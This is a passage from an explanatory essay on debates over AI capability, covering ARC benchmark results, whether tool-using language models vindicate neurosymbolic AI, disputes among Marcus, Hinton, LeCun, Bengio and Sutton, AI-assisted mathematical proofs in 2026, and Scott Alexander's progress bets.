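Part of this drop is expected by chance, because a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The group therefore retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials that repeated one test five times. Most of these failures would therefore have appeared without asking the model to use the rule in a new way, so they point to unreliability at least as much as to shallow understanding.

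When a model had written a correct program for a rule but got one of the other tests wrong, its wrong answer matched the program only 21% of the time. This result is harder to explain away, because in most of these cases the model did not follow a rule it had stated correctly. However, the group ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort and reported no human scores for the five tests. People who can solve a puzzle might also struggle to write a program for it.

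Two members of the group also worked on a larger study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026). The team generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and tested only models whose weights anyone can download. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If errors were spread at random, a model with 63% accuracy would get all ten right about 1% of the time. The models had evidently mastered some rules completely and others only in part.

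Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the networks' internal activity. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns even when their rules and scenes were quite different. The patterns for puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", did not group together as clearly. These networks form abstractions, but not always the ones the puzzles' designers had in mind. The largest commercial models may differ, but nobody outside the companies can examine them in this way.

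### Necessary but not sufficient

Marcus wrote in 2024 that passing ARC "may be necessary but certainly not sufficient for AGI", and Chollet had said much the same. If they are right, a high score removes one reason to deny that a system is generally intelligent, but does not show that it is. Language models' earlier low scores on ARC had been good evidence that they could not adapt to unfamiliar puzzles, and critics can no longer use those scores to argue this.

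Small specialised systems show that a high ARC-AGI score was never sufficient evidence of general ability. In the 2026 competition, a network with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That was about twelve times the score of the released version of o3, even though o3 could write software and discuss history. Low scores can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved an open problem in mathematics when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so failing at unfamiliar games did not mean that it was weak at everything new.

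The tests also leave out part of Chollet's definition. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes once a game begins, but not the practice it had before. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games, and OpenAI has not said enough about Astra's training for anyone to rule this out. Astra used its actions more efficiently than most people did, but it may have been a much less efficient learner overall if its training is counted.

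In 2024, Chollet proposed a different sign of AGI that doesn't depend on any one benchmark. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Many ordinary people may also find such tasks hard, in which case a low score for AI would not show the gap Chollet described.

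## Does the success of models that use code and proof checkers vindicate neurosymbolic AI?

Marcus (2025) argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that leading systems improved because developers gave neural networks symbolic tools such as Python, while making the networks larger brought diminishing returns. He thinks AI companies have adopted the approach he called for in a 2018 paper and won't admit it. That paper described deep learning as one tool among many, comparing it to a power screwdriver for people who also need hammers and pliers.

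Marcus's argument requires both that models do better with Python than without it and that Python, rather than a better network, explains why the systems of 2026 can do so much more than those of 2022. The first claim is easy to show, but the second is much harder.

### What counts as a hybrid?

Belle and Marcus define neurosymbolic AI broadly, as any framework that combines neural networks with reasoning mechanisms or uses such mechanisms to support the networks. Their definition covers at least four arrangements, which differ in how much of the system people build by hand.

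| Where the symbols are | What people build | What the network learns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the architecture or the training objective | The rules of the task | To supply the facts that the rules need | DeepProbLog |
| In a separate solver or checker | The solver and its connection to the network | To suggest promising steps | AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof |
| In a tool that the model can call | A general tool, such as Python | When to call it and what program to write | o3, Grok 4 |
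| In notes that the model writes for itself | Nothing specific to the task | The notation and how to use it | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 |

DeepProbLog connects networks to a logic program. Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits. A network looks at each image and gives a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and a hand-written rule does the addition. If P stands for the probabilities of the first digit and Q for those of the second, then

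P(sum = 3) = P(0)Q(3) + P(1)Q(2) + P(2)Q(1) + P(3)Q(0)

When the right answer is 3, training raises this total, and the network learns to read digits although nobody has labelled them. But engineers must know the rule in advance, and the number of combinations can grow very quickly on larger problems. A looser method penalises a network during training whenever it breaks a rule, but Belle and Marcus acknowledge that the network may still break the rule afterwards.

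Marcus's 2022 advice to add symbolic machinery best fits the top two rows of the table. The bottom two are closer to Browning and LeCun's prediction that networks would learn to use symbols. Much of the argument about vindication depends on whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, a debate that Belle and Marcus mention in a footnote and leave open.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

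Marcus's best examples come from Google DeepMind. The company itself described AlphaGeometry, its 2024 program for Olympiad geometry problems, as "neuro-symbolic". A simple textbook theorem shows how the program divides the work. The task is to prove that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are equal too.

1. A symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry to the given facts and derives everything it can. If that includes the goal, the proof is finished.
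2. If not, a language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a point D halfway between B and C.
3. The engine starts again with the new point. BD now equals CD, so the triangles ABD and ACD have three equal sides, and the angles at B and C must match.
4. If the engine is still stuck, the language model suggests something else.

The engine makes no logical mistakes, but it could add endless points and lines and has no good way to choose among them. The network, trained on examples the engine generated, is good at choosing. Because the engine still has to derive every step, a bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the proof wrong. On DeepMind's set of 30 Olympiad problems, the engine solved 14 without the network and 25 with it, while GPT-4 on its own solved none. These results are strong evidence that a hybrid can beat either of its parts.

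Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, describes a similar structure in AlphaProof, which handled algebra and number theory. A language model feeds a search through formal proofs, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Marcus admired the result but called one part of it "a kind of cheat" because people had first translated the problems into formal language.

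The following year's Olympiad supported his argument less. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached gold level with a language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Each solved five of the six problems, and people graded the proofs. OpenAI said its model had no access to tools. Neither company used a separate solver, which had seemed essential in 2024, and both did better than that year's result.

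Marcus could reply that symbolic programs helped to train those models. He suspects that most companies train on data generated by symbolic rules, and notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek has said it does. This is a reasonable point about where the models' skill came from, but a program that produces or marks practice problems is not part of the system that later solves new ones. The result therefore still counts against the claim that a reasoning system needs a symbolic engine inside it.

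### Python and the leaked source code

Marcus's first evidence about tools is a small experiment. ChatGPT, apparently without Python, tried to fill a five-by-five crossword grid and reported that one of the down words was REACT, but the letters in its grid spelled RCRCT. With Python, o3 quickly produced grids in which every word was real.

Marcus thinks the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 vindicated neurosymbolic AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, the model's score levelled off as xAI added computation, but rose sharply when the model could use tools. Marcus admits that the units on the chart's computation axis were unclear. Grok 4's tools also included web search, so some of the gain may have come from looking up facts. Marcus writes that companies are building in the capacity to use tools rather than having models learn it, but xAI had used reinforcement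 learning to teach Grok 4 to use its tools. The code interpreter is built in, but the model decides when to use it and writes the program it runs.

Marcus's boldest claim is about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the agent's source code by including a debugging file in a routine update, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to print.ts, a file with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and conditions nested 12 deep, and compared it to classical symbolic AI. He concluded: "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

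The leak does not support that conclusion. All large programs are full of if-then conditions, and print.ts makes up less than 1% of the exposed code. To find out what makes Claude Code good, one would have to change either the model or the program while keeping the other fixed. Simon Willison's account of late 2025 comes close to a test of changing the model, because he credits new models with making coding agents dependable. The ARC-AGI-3 games come close to a test of changing the program, and the result supports Marcus, because GPT-5.6 Sol did far better once a harness made it write each game's rules as a program.

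So the neural and symbolic parts both matter, and neither result justifies crediting only one. Marcus himself calls Claude Code's symbolic part "a mess" and neurosymbolic AI only a starting point. He also doubts that attaching a code interpreter to a language model is the right way to combine neural and symbolic methods.

### The bitter lesson, and learning to use a tool

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against adding symbols by hand in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He found that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a task. For example, chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed to copy how experts understand the game. Scientific American reports that Sutton still thinks "adding a symbolic,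 more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

But Sutton argues against hand-crafted knowledge, and symbols don't always encode that kind of knowledge. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and AlphaProof uses both. The lesson counts against systems like DeepProbLog, where engineers write the rules for each task. It hardly applies to a model that writes its own Python programs, because Python contains no knowledge of crosswords or geometry. Lean's library, mathlib, falls in between, because people assembled it by hand over years, but it is more a collection of results than a set of instructions for finding new ones.

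LeCun's objection is more technical: logic is discrete, so a network cannot learn through it by gradients. DeepProbLog avoids the problem by working with probabilities, which change smoothly. Reinforcement learning avoids it in another way. In its simplest form, the update is

change in weights = r × R × (gradient of log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the program it wrote, R is the reward for the result, and r sets the size of the step. Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem and three of them return the right answer. Training makes those three more likely. It needs to know how the weights affect the probability of writing each program, but not how a slight change to the program would affect its output. LeCun is right that an error cannot pass back through a Python interpreter, but a network can learn to use the interpreter anyway.

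With this method, one reward for a whole program gives little information about which line was wrong, and a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Models therefore benefit from first being trained on a great deal of human code. This is an advantage of training on large amounts of text, and defenders of scaling would have expected a network to acquire symbolic skills this way. Marcus can call the result a hybrid, but people did not have to design its symbolic reasoning.

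### The proofs of autumn 2026

The 372 mathematical results in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, from October 2026, came from an unreleased general model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI said a single agent produced almost all of them, each from a single prompt. This partly answers Marcus, who had asked whether the model wrote each proof in one go and had Lean check it afterwards, or went back and forth with Lean. A single prompt rules out step-by-step human guidance, but an agent can still run a checker many times before it finishes.

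One result that came with a Lean certificate was the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes text messages from the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help, but wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code". That is hard to describe as looking up a similar proof. Nor could the proof checker have invented the construction, because it only checks the proofs it is given.

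Later that month, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked Lean proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps, and the hypothesis held that every method needs time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic published its own refutation and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so this result contained an idea that people could understand. Programs that solve such problems are standard tools of symbolic AI, and the idea for an algorithm that is faster, at least in theory, came from a system built on a neural network.

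The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended more on both people and Lean. Levent Alpöge steered the search. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then moved on to one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and he says Claude made a vital suggestion near the end. He released the proof as Lean code instead of a paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) points out that its 17 million lines are probably more than people have ever written in Lean. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

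Nobody could have checked that by reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) how they did it in about a day:

- The statement to prove was the one already in mathlib, which experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

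Two of those checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026) logged many of the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* and used Claude Code to run them, but the checkers determined the results.

This is Marcus's strongest case. If a model made one mistake per million lines, the chance that a 17-million-line proof would be entirely correct is about e^−17, or one in 24 million. A proof checker solves this problem by rejecting each faulty step until the model repairs it. Without a checker, a purely neural system would need implausibly high accuracy to produce a correct proof of this length, and people would still have no way of knowing that it was correct.

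Yet Lean had existed for more than a decade without anyone using it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Python is much older. The symbolic tools were already available in 2022, and the biggest change since then was in networks' ability to use them. Although the checker explains why one can trust the proof, it explains much less about why the proof arrived in 2026.

The proofs do not establish how far this ability extends. Marcus wrote in October that OpenAI's system might be a step towards general intelligence or might work only in fields where a program can check the answer. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning about AI, argued that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Yudkowsky and Marcus both treat testability as the condition for success, but they disagree about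 how much valuable work can be tested.

### A symbolic solver on its own

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that tackles ARC puzzles without a neural network. Most comparisons of this kind start with a large network and add a tool. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search to find short programs that reproduce the example grids, repeatedly altering candidate programs while hand-written pattern detectors guide the search towards likely ideas. It favours candidates that are accurate and simple, on the principle that a rule which describes the examples briefly probably captures something real about them.

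AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Its score is low compared with the best systems of 2026, but more than four times that of the released version of o3. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The best competition entry of 2025 had scored 24%, though the two figures may come from different sets of puzzles.

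This is direct evidence that a symbolic solver can add to a neural one at almost no cost. It is weaker evidence that the symbols themselves helped, because combining any two systems that make different mistakes tends to raise the score. A fairer test would pair NVARC with a second, unrelated network. The small network trained from scratch, which reached 35.69% in 2026, did slightly better than the pair. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

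### What would settle it?

A cleaner experiment would train two models with the same data and computation. The first would have tools for running code and checking proofs, in training and in use, and the second would have neither. Marcus's view implies that the second model would keep failing on long, exact problems however large it became. If the gap between the models shrank steadily as they grew, the tools would look more like a convenience, as a calculator is for someone who can already do arithmetic. The 2025 Olympiad results hint at a shrinking gap, but they are weak evidence because outsiders don't know how the companies trained their models.

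If companies found that they could stop hallucinations only by building in something like the database of records that Marcus proposed in 2001, that would vindicate his remedy far more clearly than a model's use of Python does. But if models become reliable when people give them only general tools, he will have been right that symbols matter and largely wrong that people would have to build them in.

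The question Marcus raised in October needs to be tested outside mathematics and code. One could train a model only on problems that a program can check, then have doctors or lawyers judge its work on cases no program can check. If its errors on those cases fell along with its errors in mathematics, its skill would be more general than Marcus suspects. If it kept proving theorems but made as many medical and legal mistakes as before, Marcus would have been right to compare the Riemann proof to Deep Blue.

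## What do the critics and the deep learning pioneers really dispute?

Experiments can settle some of the argument over symbols, but part of it concerns old grievances and who deserves credit. Marcus's best-known opponents are Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. They disagree with him about how much engineers must build into a network before training and whether it can learn to handle symbols by itself, but much less about whether scaling is enough.

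### Hinton and the aether

In a 2015 talk at Stanford, Hinton compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, as Marcus (2020) recounts in *The Next Decade in AI*. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound travels through air and ripples through water, so they wrongly assumed that light needed a medium too. Hinton thought symbolic AI rested on the same kind of mistake. The reasoning systems people knew, such as formal logic, worked on symbolic expressions, so they assumed that the mind must as well.

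In his slides for *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, Hinton concludes from the example of translation that a thought is a large pattern of activity and "not anything like a symbolic expression". A neural network can translate a sentence by turning it into such a pattern and then turning the pattern into a sentence in another language. It can do this even though translation looks ideal for symbolic AI, since the input and output are both strings of symbols and linguists already know many of the rules.

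Translation shows that a system can take in and produce symbols without anyone writing the rules in between, but the pattern could still be a structured expression in another form. Marcus, who was speaking at the same workshop, raised a version of this objection. Hinton's final proposal looked to him like a neural version of a stack, a symbolic structure from which a program retrieves the newest item first. According to Marcus's Nautilus essay, he asked Hinton about this at the coffee break, and Hinton refused to answer and told him to go away.

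In 1990 Hinton edited a journal issue on combining neural networks with symbols, but he later told European Union leaders that investing more in symbolic methods would be "a huge mistake". Marcus likes to quote Hinton's 2020 remark to *MIT Technology Review* that deep learning will be able to do everything. In the same answer, Hinton said this would take quite a few conceptual breakthroughs, so he was not claiming that scaling is enough.

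The programme of a later event, *A debate within the community*, listed Hinton and Marcus as opponents on whether language models understand language and whether they can be made reliable. Hinton could be right about understanding and Marcus about reliability.

### LeCun and the ten innate elements

On 5 October 2017 Marcus debated LeCun at New York University. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness called the event *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* In a machine, "innate" means built in by engineers before training. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, later put the question as a formula:

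cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Marcus proposed ten built-in elements, including objects, causality, operations over variables and cost-benefit analysis. The moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun, who said that none of the ten needed to be innate.

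One of the ten was the ability to recognise a thing wherever it appears, which LeCun had built into his own convolutional networks. In his 1989 paper on them, he concluded that networks generalise better when more knowledge is built in. But LeCun can hold both views, because building something in may reduce the data a network needs without being necessary. In 2020 Google researchers tested a transformer with much less of this structure built in. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on a moderate number of pictures, but matched or beat them after training on hundreds of millions.

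Marcus is more convincing about AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described as starting from a blank slate. Its engineers had built in the rules, a method for searching through moves, and the assumption that rotating the board doesn't affect the game. They left out that last assumption for chess, where it is false. No learning method can start from nothing, so the dispute is about how much to build in. Marcus admitted that nobody had systematically tested which built-in knowledge helps across many kinds of problem.

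The argument continued on Twitter in November 2018, when LeCun wrote that since deep learning existed and AGI did not, "it's quite obvious to everyone that we are missing something" (reproduced in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter*). He claimed only that deep learning, which he defined as gradient-based learning of non-linear functions, would be part of the solution. So more than three years before the Nautilus essay, he had already accepted that deep learning alone was not enough for AGI.

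### Bengio and the meaning of "deep learning"

Marcus and Bengio debated in Montreal on 23 December 2019. Twelve days earlier, Bengio had given a talk about what he called System 2 deep learning. "System 2" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, deliberate thought. In Bengio's example, reported in TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), you can chat while driving a familiar route, but in a strange town you have to read the signs and think. Bengio wanted networks to acquire this deliberate thinking so that they could handle causes and unfamiliar situations.

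That is close to Marcus's own complaint. His debate with Bengio was friendly, and *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article on the Twitter quarrel, calls it "remarkably civil". AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020) reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems and differed over terminology and history. Montreal.AI's page *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio* lists five replies they published to each other within ten days, one of them just Bengio's definition of deep learning.

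Which side can claim a success depends on how deep learning is defined. A network that learns to reason with variables is a success for deep learning if the term covers any training by gradients, but a departure from it if the term means the networks of 2019. Marcus noticed that Bengio had talked about passing variables by name, a standard technique in programming languages, but he also recalls Bengio denying that symbol manipulation was needed.

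Bengio and Marcus differed more substantially over method. Bengio wanted networks to discover separate modules and causal relations from data. Marcus was sympathetic, but thought this would not be enough without explicit abstract knowledge and detailed internal models of the world. Researchers can test whether it is enough, whatever they call the resulting system.

### Where each of them stands

The table also includes Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist.

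| | Must engineers build in much structure? | Can networks learn to handle symbols? | Will language models lead to general intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | No | Yes, without symbolic expressions inside | Expects deep learning to get there, after more breakthroughs (2020) |
| LeCun | Some, but not symbols | Yes | No (2026) |
| Bengio | Some, to help networks find modules and causes | Yes, as part of System 2 | Wants alternatives to pure scaling |
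| Sutton | As little as possible | Agents should learn what they need from experience | No (2025) |
| Sutskever | Doubts that it explains how well people learn | Proposes no symbolic component | Something important is missing (2025) |
| Marcus | Yes | Possibly, given the right starting point | Not on their own |

### The doubts of 2025 and 2026

LeCun has long had doubts about language models. Vodrahalli's notes on a 2017 lecture, *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*, record him saying that the field had not worked out some basic principles. A few months later he called language "sort of an epiphenomenon" of human intelligence, according to foldl.me's post *LeCun: Language is the next frontier for AI—or not*. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company, now called AMI Labs, that builds world models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that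 he considers language models a dead end.

LeCun had not changed his mind by 12 October 2026, six days after OpenAI released its mathematical results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports a talk in Seoul in which he said that the next breakthrough would come from systems that predict the physical world. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. He accepted that language models do well at programming and mathematics, but attributed this to the predictable sequences in those fields.

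That explanation fits the new proofs poorly, because an expert in the field found one of their constructions bizarre. Marcus's explanation, that a program can check the answers, is better. The teenager example is also less decisive than it looks, because teenagers have watched things move for more than fifteen years before they start driving. LeCun sees this as a reason to let machines learn by observing the world, but Marcus could use the same example as evidence for innate knowledge of objects.

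In September 2025, Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that he objected to language models because they learn what a person would say, not what will happen if they act. He argued that they have no goal in the world, so they cannot find out as they work whether they did the right thing. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Two months later Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He thought models generalised dramatically worse than people. He later added that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that something important would still be missing. He therefore accepted the insufficiency claim but rejected the slowdown claim.

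Sutskever also argued against explaining the gap by innate knowledge. Evolution may have prepared people to see and walk, but it hardly prepared them to do mathematics or write programs, which they also learn from little data. He inferred that people have a better general way of learning. Marcus could reply that a built-in ability to handle variables would help with both of those subjects.

### Did they concede Marcus's case?

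Marcus's *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, written after the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, says that the machine learning community "has finally started to come around" and cites Sutton's keynote at the conference as evidence.

He is right about the slogan. Sutskever's change of emphasis matters most, because he had led research at the company that did most to promote scaling. But LeCun and Bengio had little to concede. They and Hinton had already spoken about deep learning's limits at a conference in New York in early 2020, according to *Meeting of the Minds*. Sutton had never championed language models either.

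A researcher can also doubt language models without accepting symbols. Sutton thinks these models rely too heavily on human knowledge, whereas Marcus thinks they contain too little of it in explicit form, so following Sutton's advice would take the field further from what Marcus wants. LeCun has rejected the neurosymbolic approach too.

Marcus has a better claim to have anticipated LeCun's world models. In 2020 he wrote that AI would remain unreliable unless it reasoned over detailed internal models of the world. LeCun's 2022 design for an intelligent machine has a world model and five other built-in modules, one of which is hard-wired to measure the machine's discomfort. Marcus found the design remarkably close to his own and thought the main difference was how much structure and existing knowledge to build in. That difference is large, because LeCun wants almost everything in the world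 model to be learned.

Marcus also has support from other researchers. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority of members said neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and most wanted symbolic AI to play a large role. But the survey predates the results of 2026, and the association has always included many people who work on symbolic methods.

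The famous doubters all have a stake in the dispute. Constantin (2026) notes in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* that LeCun issued his warning while raising $1 billion for his own company, and Sutskever runs a company that competes with the large laboratories. Their arguments therefore deserve more weight than the number of eminent people who agree.

### Altman's logarithm

Marcus's quarrel with Sam Altman has had less scientific content. After mocking Marcus in 2022, Altman answered the reports of late 2024 by posting that there was no wall. In February 2025 he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds as much intelligence as going from $10 billion to $100 billion. Marcus had warned of such diminishing returns. Altman argued that each equal step in intelligence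 is worth far more than the one before. The two could therefore agree on how intelligence grows with resources and still disagree about whether the gains justify the spending, or whether added resources improve reliability at all.

### Credit, money and access

Much of the remaining bitterness is about credit. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus complains that LeCun is now endorsing symbol manipulation "and acting as if nobody said otherwise". He is partly right, since LeCun had co-written the 2015 call to replace symbolic rules and dismissed Marcus's 2018 defence of hybrids as "mostly wrong". But Marcus acknowledges that he did not invent the idea, and LeCun was openly dissatisfied with existing methods by 2017.

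Marcus believes the hostility harmed him. In Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he recalls that a reviewer delayed publication of his 1998 paper by calling it a "terrorist attack" on the field. He says his later campaign against scaling nearly ended his career. The campaign also brought him more than 90,000 newsletter subscribers.

He also blames Hinton's campaign for steering research money away from symbols. Hinton's slides describe the opposite happening in earlier decades, when symbolic AI "wiped out" simple neural networks. They also list about 190 million Canadian dollars raised from governments and industry for the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto. Deep learning's successes in speech, images and translation between 2009 and 2014 are a more likely reason for such sums than Hinton's dislike of symbols. Still, funders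 who listened only to deep learning researchers may have neglected methods that later proved useful in combination with neural networks.

The most practical problem was access to the models. In 2020 OpenAI did not give Marcus and Ernest Davis access to GPT-3, so another researcher ran their tests for them, including the story about the juice. In 2022 Marcus offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day. Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he expected them to find the failures. The bet could not have settled their disagreement, which was about how quickly such failures would become rarer. Measuring that requires giving the same unpublished questions to each new model, and outsiders can do so before a release only if the company lets them.

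## Have the critics moved the goalposts?

Critics move the goalposts when they name a test, let others think that passing it would settle the question, and replace it after a machine passes. Marcus had said in 2024 that ARC was not a sufficient test, so he could ask for more in 2026 without moving the goalposts. A new test may also measure the same thing better. In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 defends the ARC-AGI series this way, because Chollet had defined what he meant by intelligence in 2019.

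Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* accuses people in general of moving the goalposts. Scott Alexander's *My Bet*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, directs the accusation at Marcus and describes a repeating cycle. A company releases an impressive model, and somebody, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and argues that these require true intelligence. Within a year or two a bigger model can do them, and the objectors find slightly harder tasks and say the same about those.

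### The same prompts on a newer model

As evidence, Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that Marcus had published in January 2020. GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, had completed these prompts absurdly. For example, it added one trophy to two and got five. Alexander also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's own examples to the training data. The newer model got five right if he marked strictly and seven if he marked generously.

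Alexander then tried six prompts that Marcus and Davis had used against the original GPT-3 in August 2020. In the cranberry juice prompt, the original model had the person die, while the newer model had the person take a sip to check the taste. He gave the newer model 4.5 out of 6.

Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that the models were now more likely to get any given example right, but saw "zero qualitative change" because they still had no internal model of the world. He also reported a flaw that Davis had found in the retest. Alexander had used only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed if other answers had got worse.

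This matters because language models answer partly at random. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. It fails about 50 of them, and if someone asks those 50 again, it will get about 25 right. It will seem to have improved, but it would also fail about 25 of the questions it got right before if asked those again. When Davis reran the full set of questions, he found a much smaller improvement than Alexander had, with fewer wild answers, some new successes and some new failures.

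Davis was right about the method, but results from later models have supported Alexander's forecast. In a later exchange on Astral Codex Ten, a reader wrote that current models handle Marcus's old GPT-2 examples perfectly well. Alexander claimed in his title that size was the reason for the improvement, but neither result shows this, because OpenAI had also begun to use reinforcement learning.

How much a success should count depends on whether the question is new. Suppose a model that doesn't understand everyday events has a 90% chance of failing a new question, and a model that does understand them has a 50% chance. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks understanding by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. A success multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2, which is a bigger change. If the question has been public for years, both kinds of model may have trained on the answer, so a success is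 little evidence of understanding. Marcus can therefore discount successes on his published examples. But if he counts failures on new questions as evidence for his view, he has to count successes on equally new questions as evidence against it.

Alexander also asked a five-year-old the questions. She got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. He argued on Astral Codex Ten that she was using the same mental processes as an adult, only less well, so frequent mistakes don't prove that an ability is missing. His logic is sound, though one child is a tiny sample. He added that Marcus might still be right that language models lack something people have, but that none of Marcus's examples had identified it.

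### The wager on pictures

One of Alexander's readers, Vitor, thought that image generators could not follow complex instructions without an internal model of the world. The two bet $100 on five prompts, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

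In June 2022 DALL-E 2 passed none of them, and it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory with Google's Imagen. Readers objected, raters at the data-labelling company Surge AI judged that the model had passed only one of the five prompts, and Alexander withdrew his claim. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* found that a later Google model passed four of the five, and Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts how the bet ended.

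| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had claimed 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 or 4, depending on the judge |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

The writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as the judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

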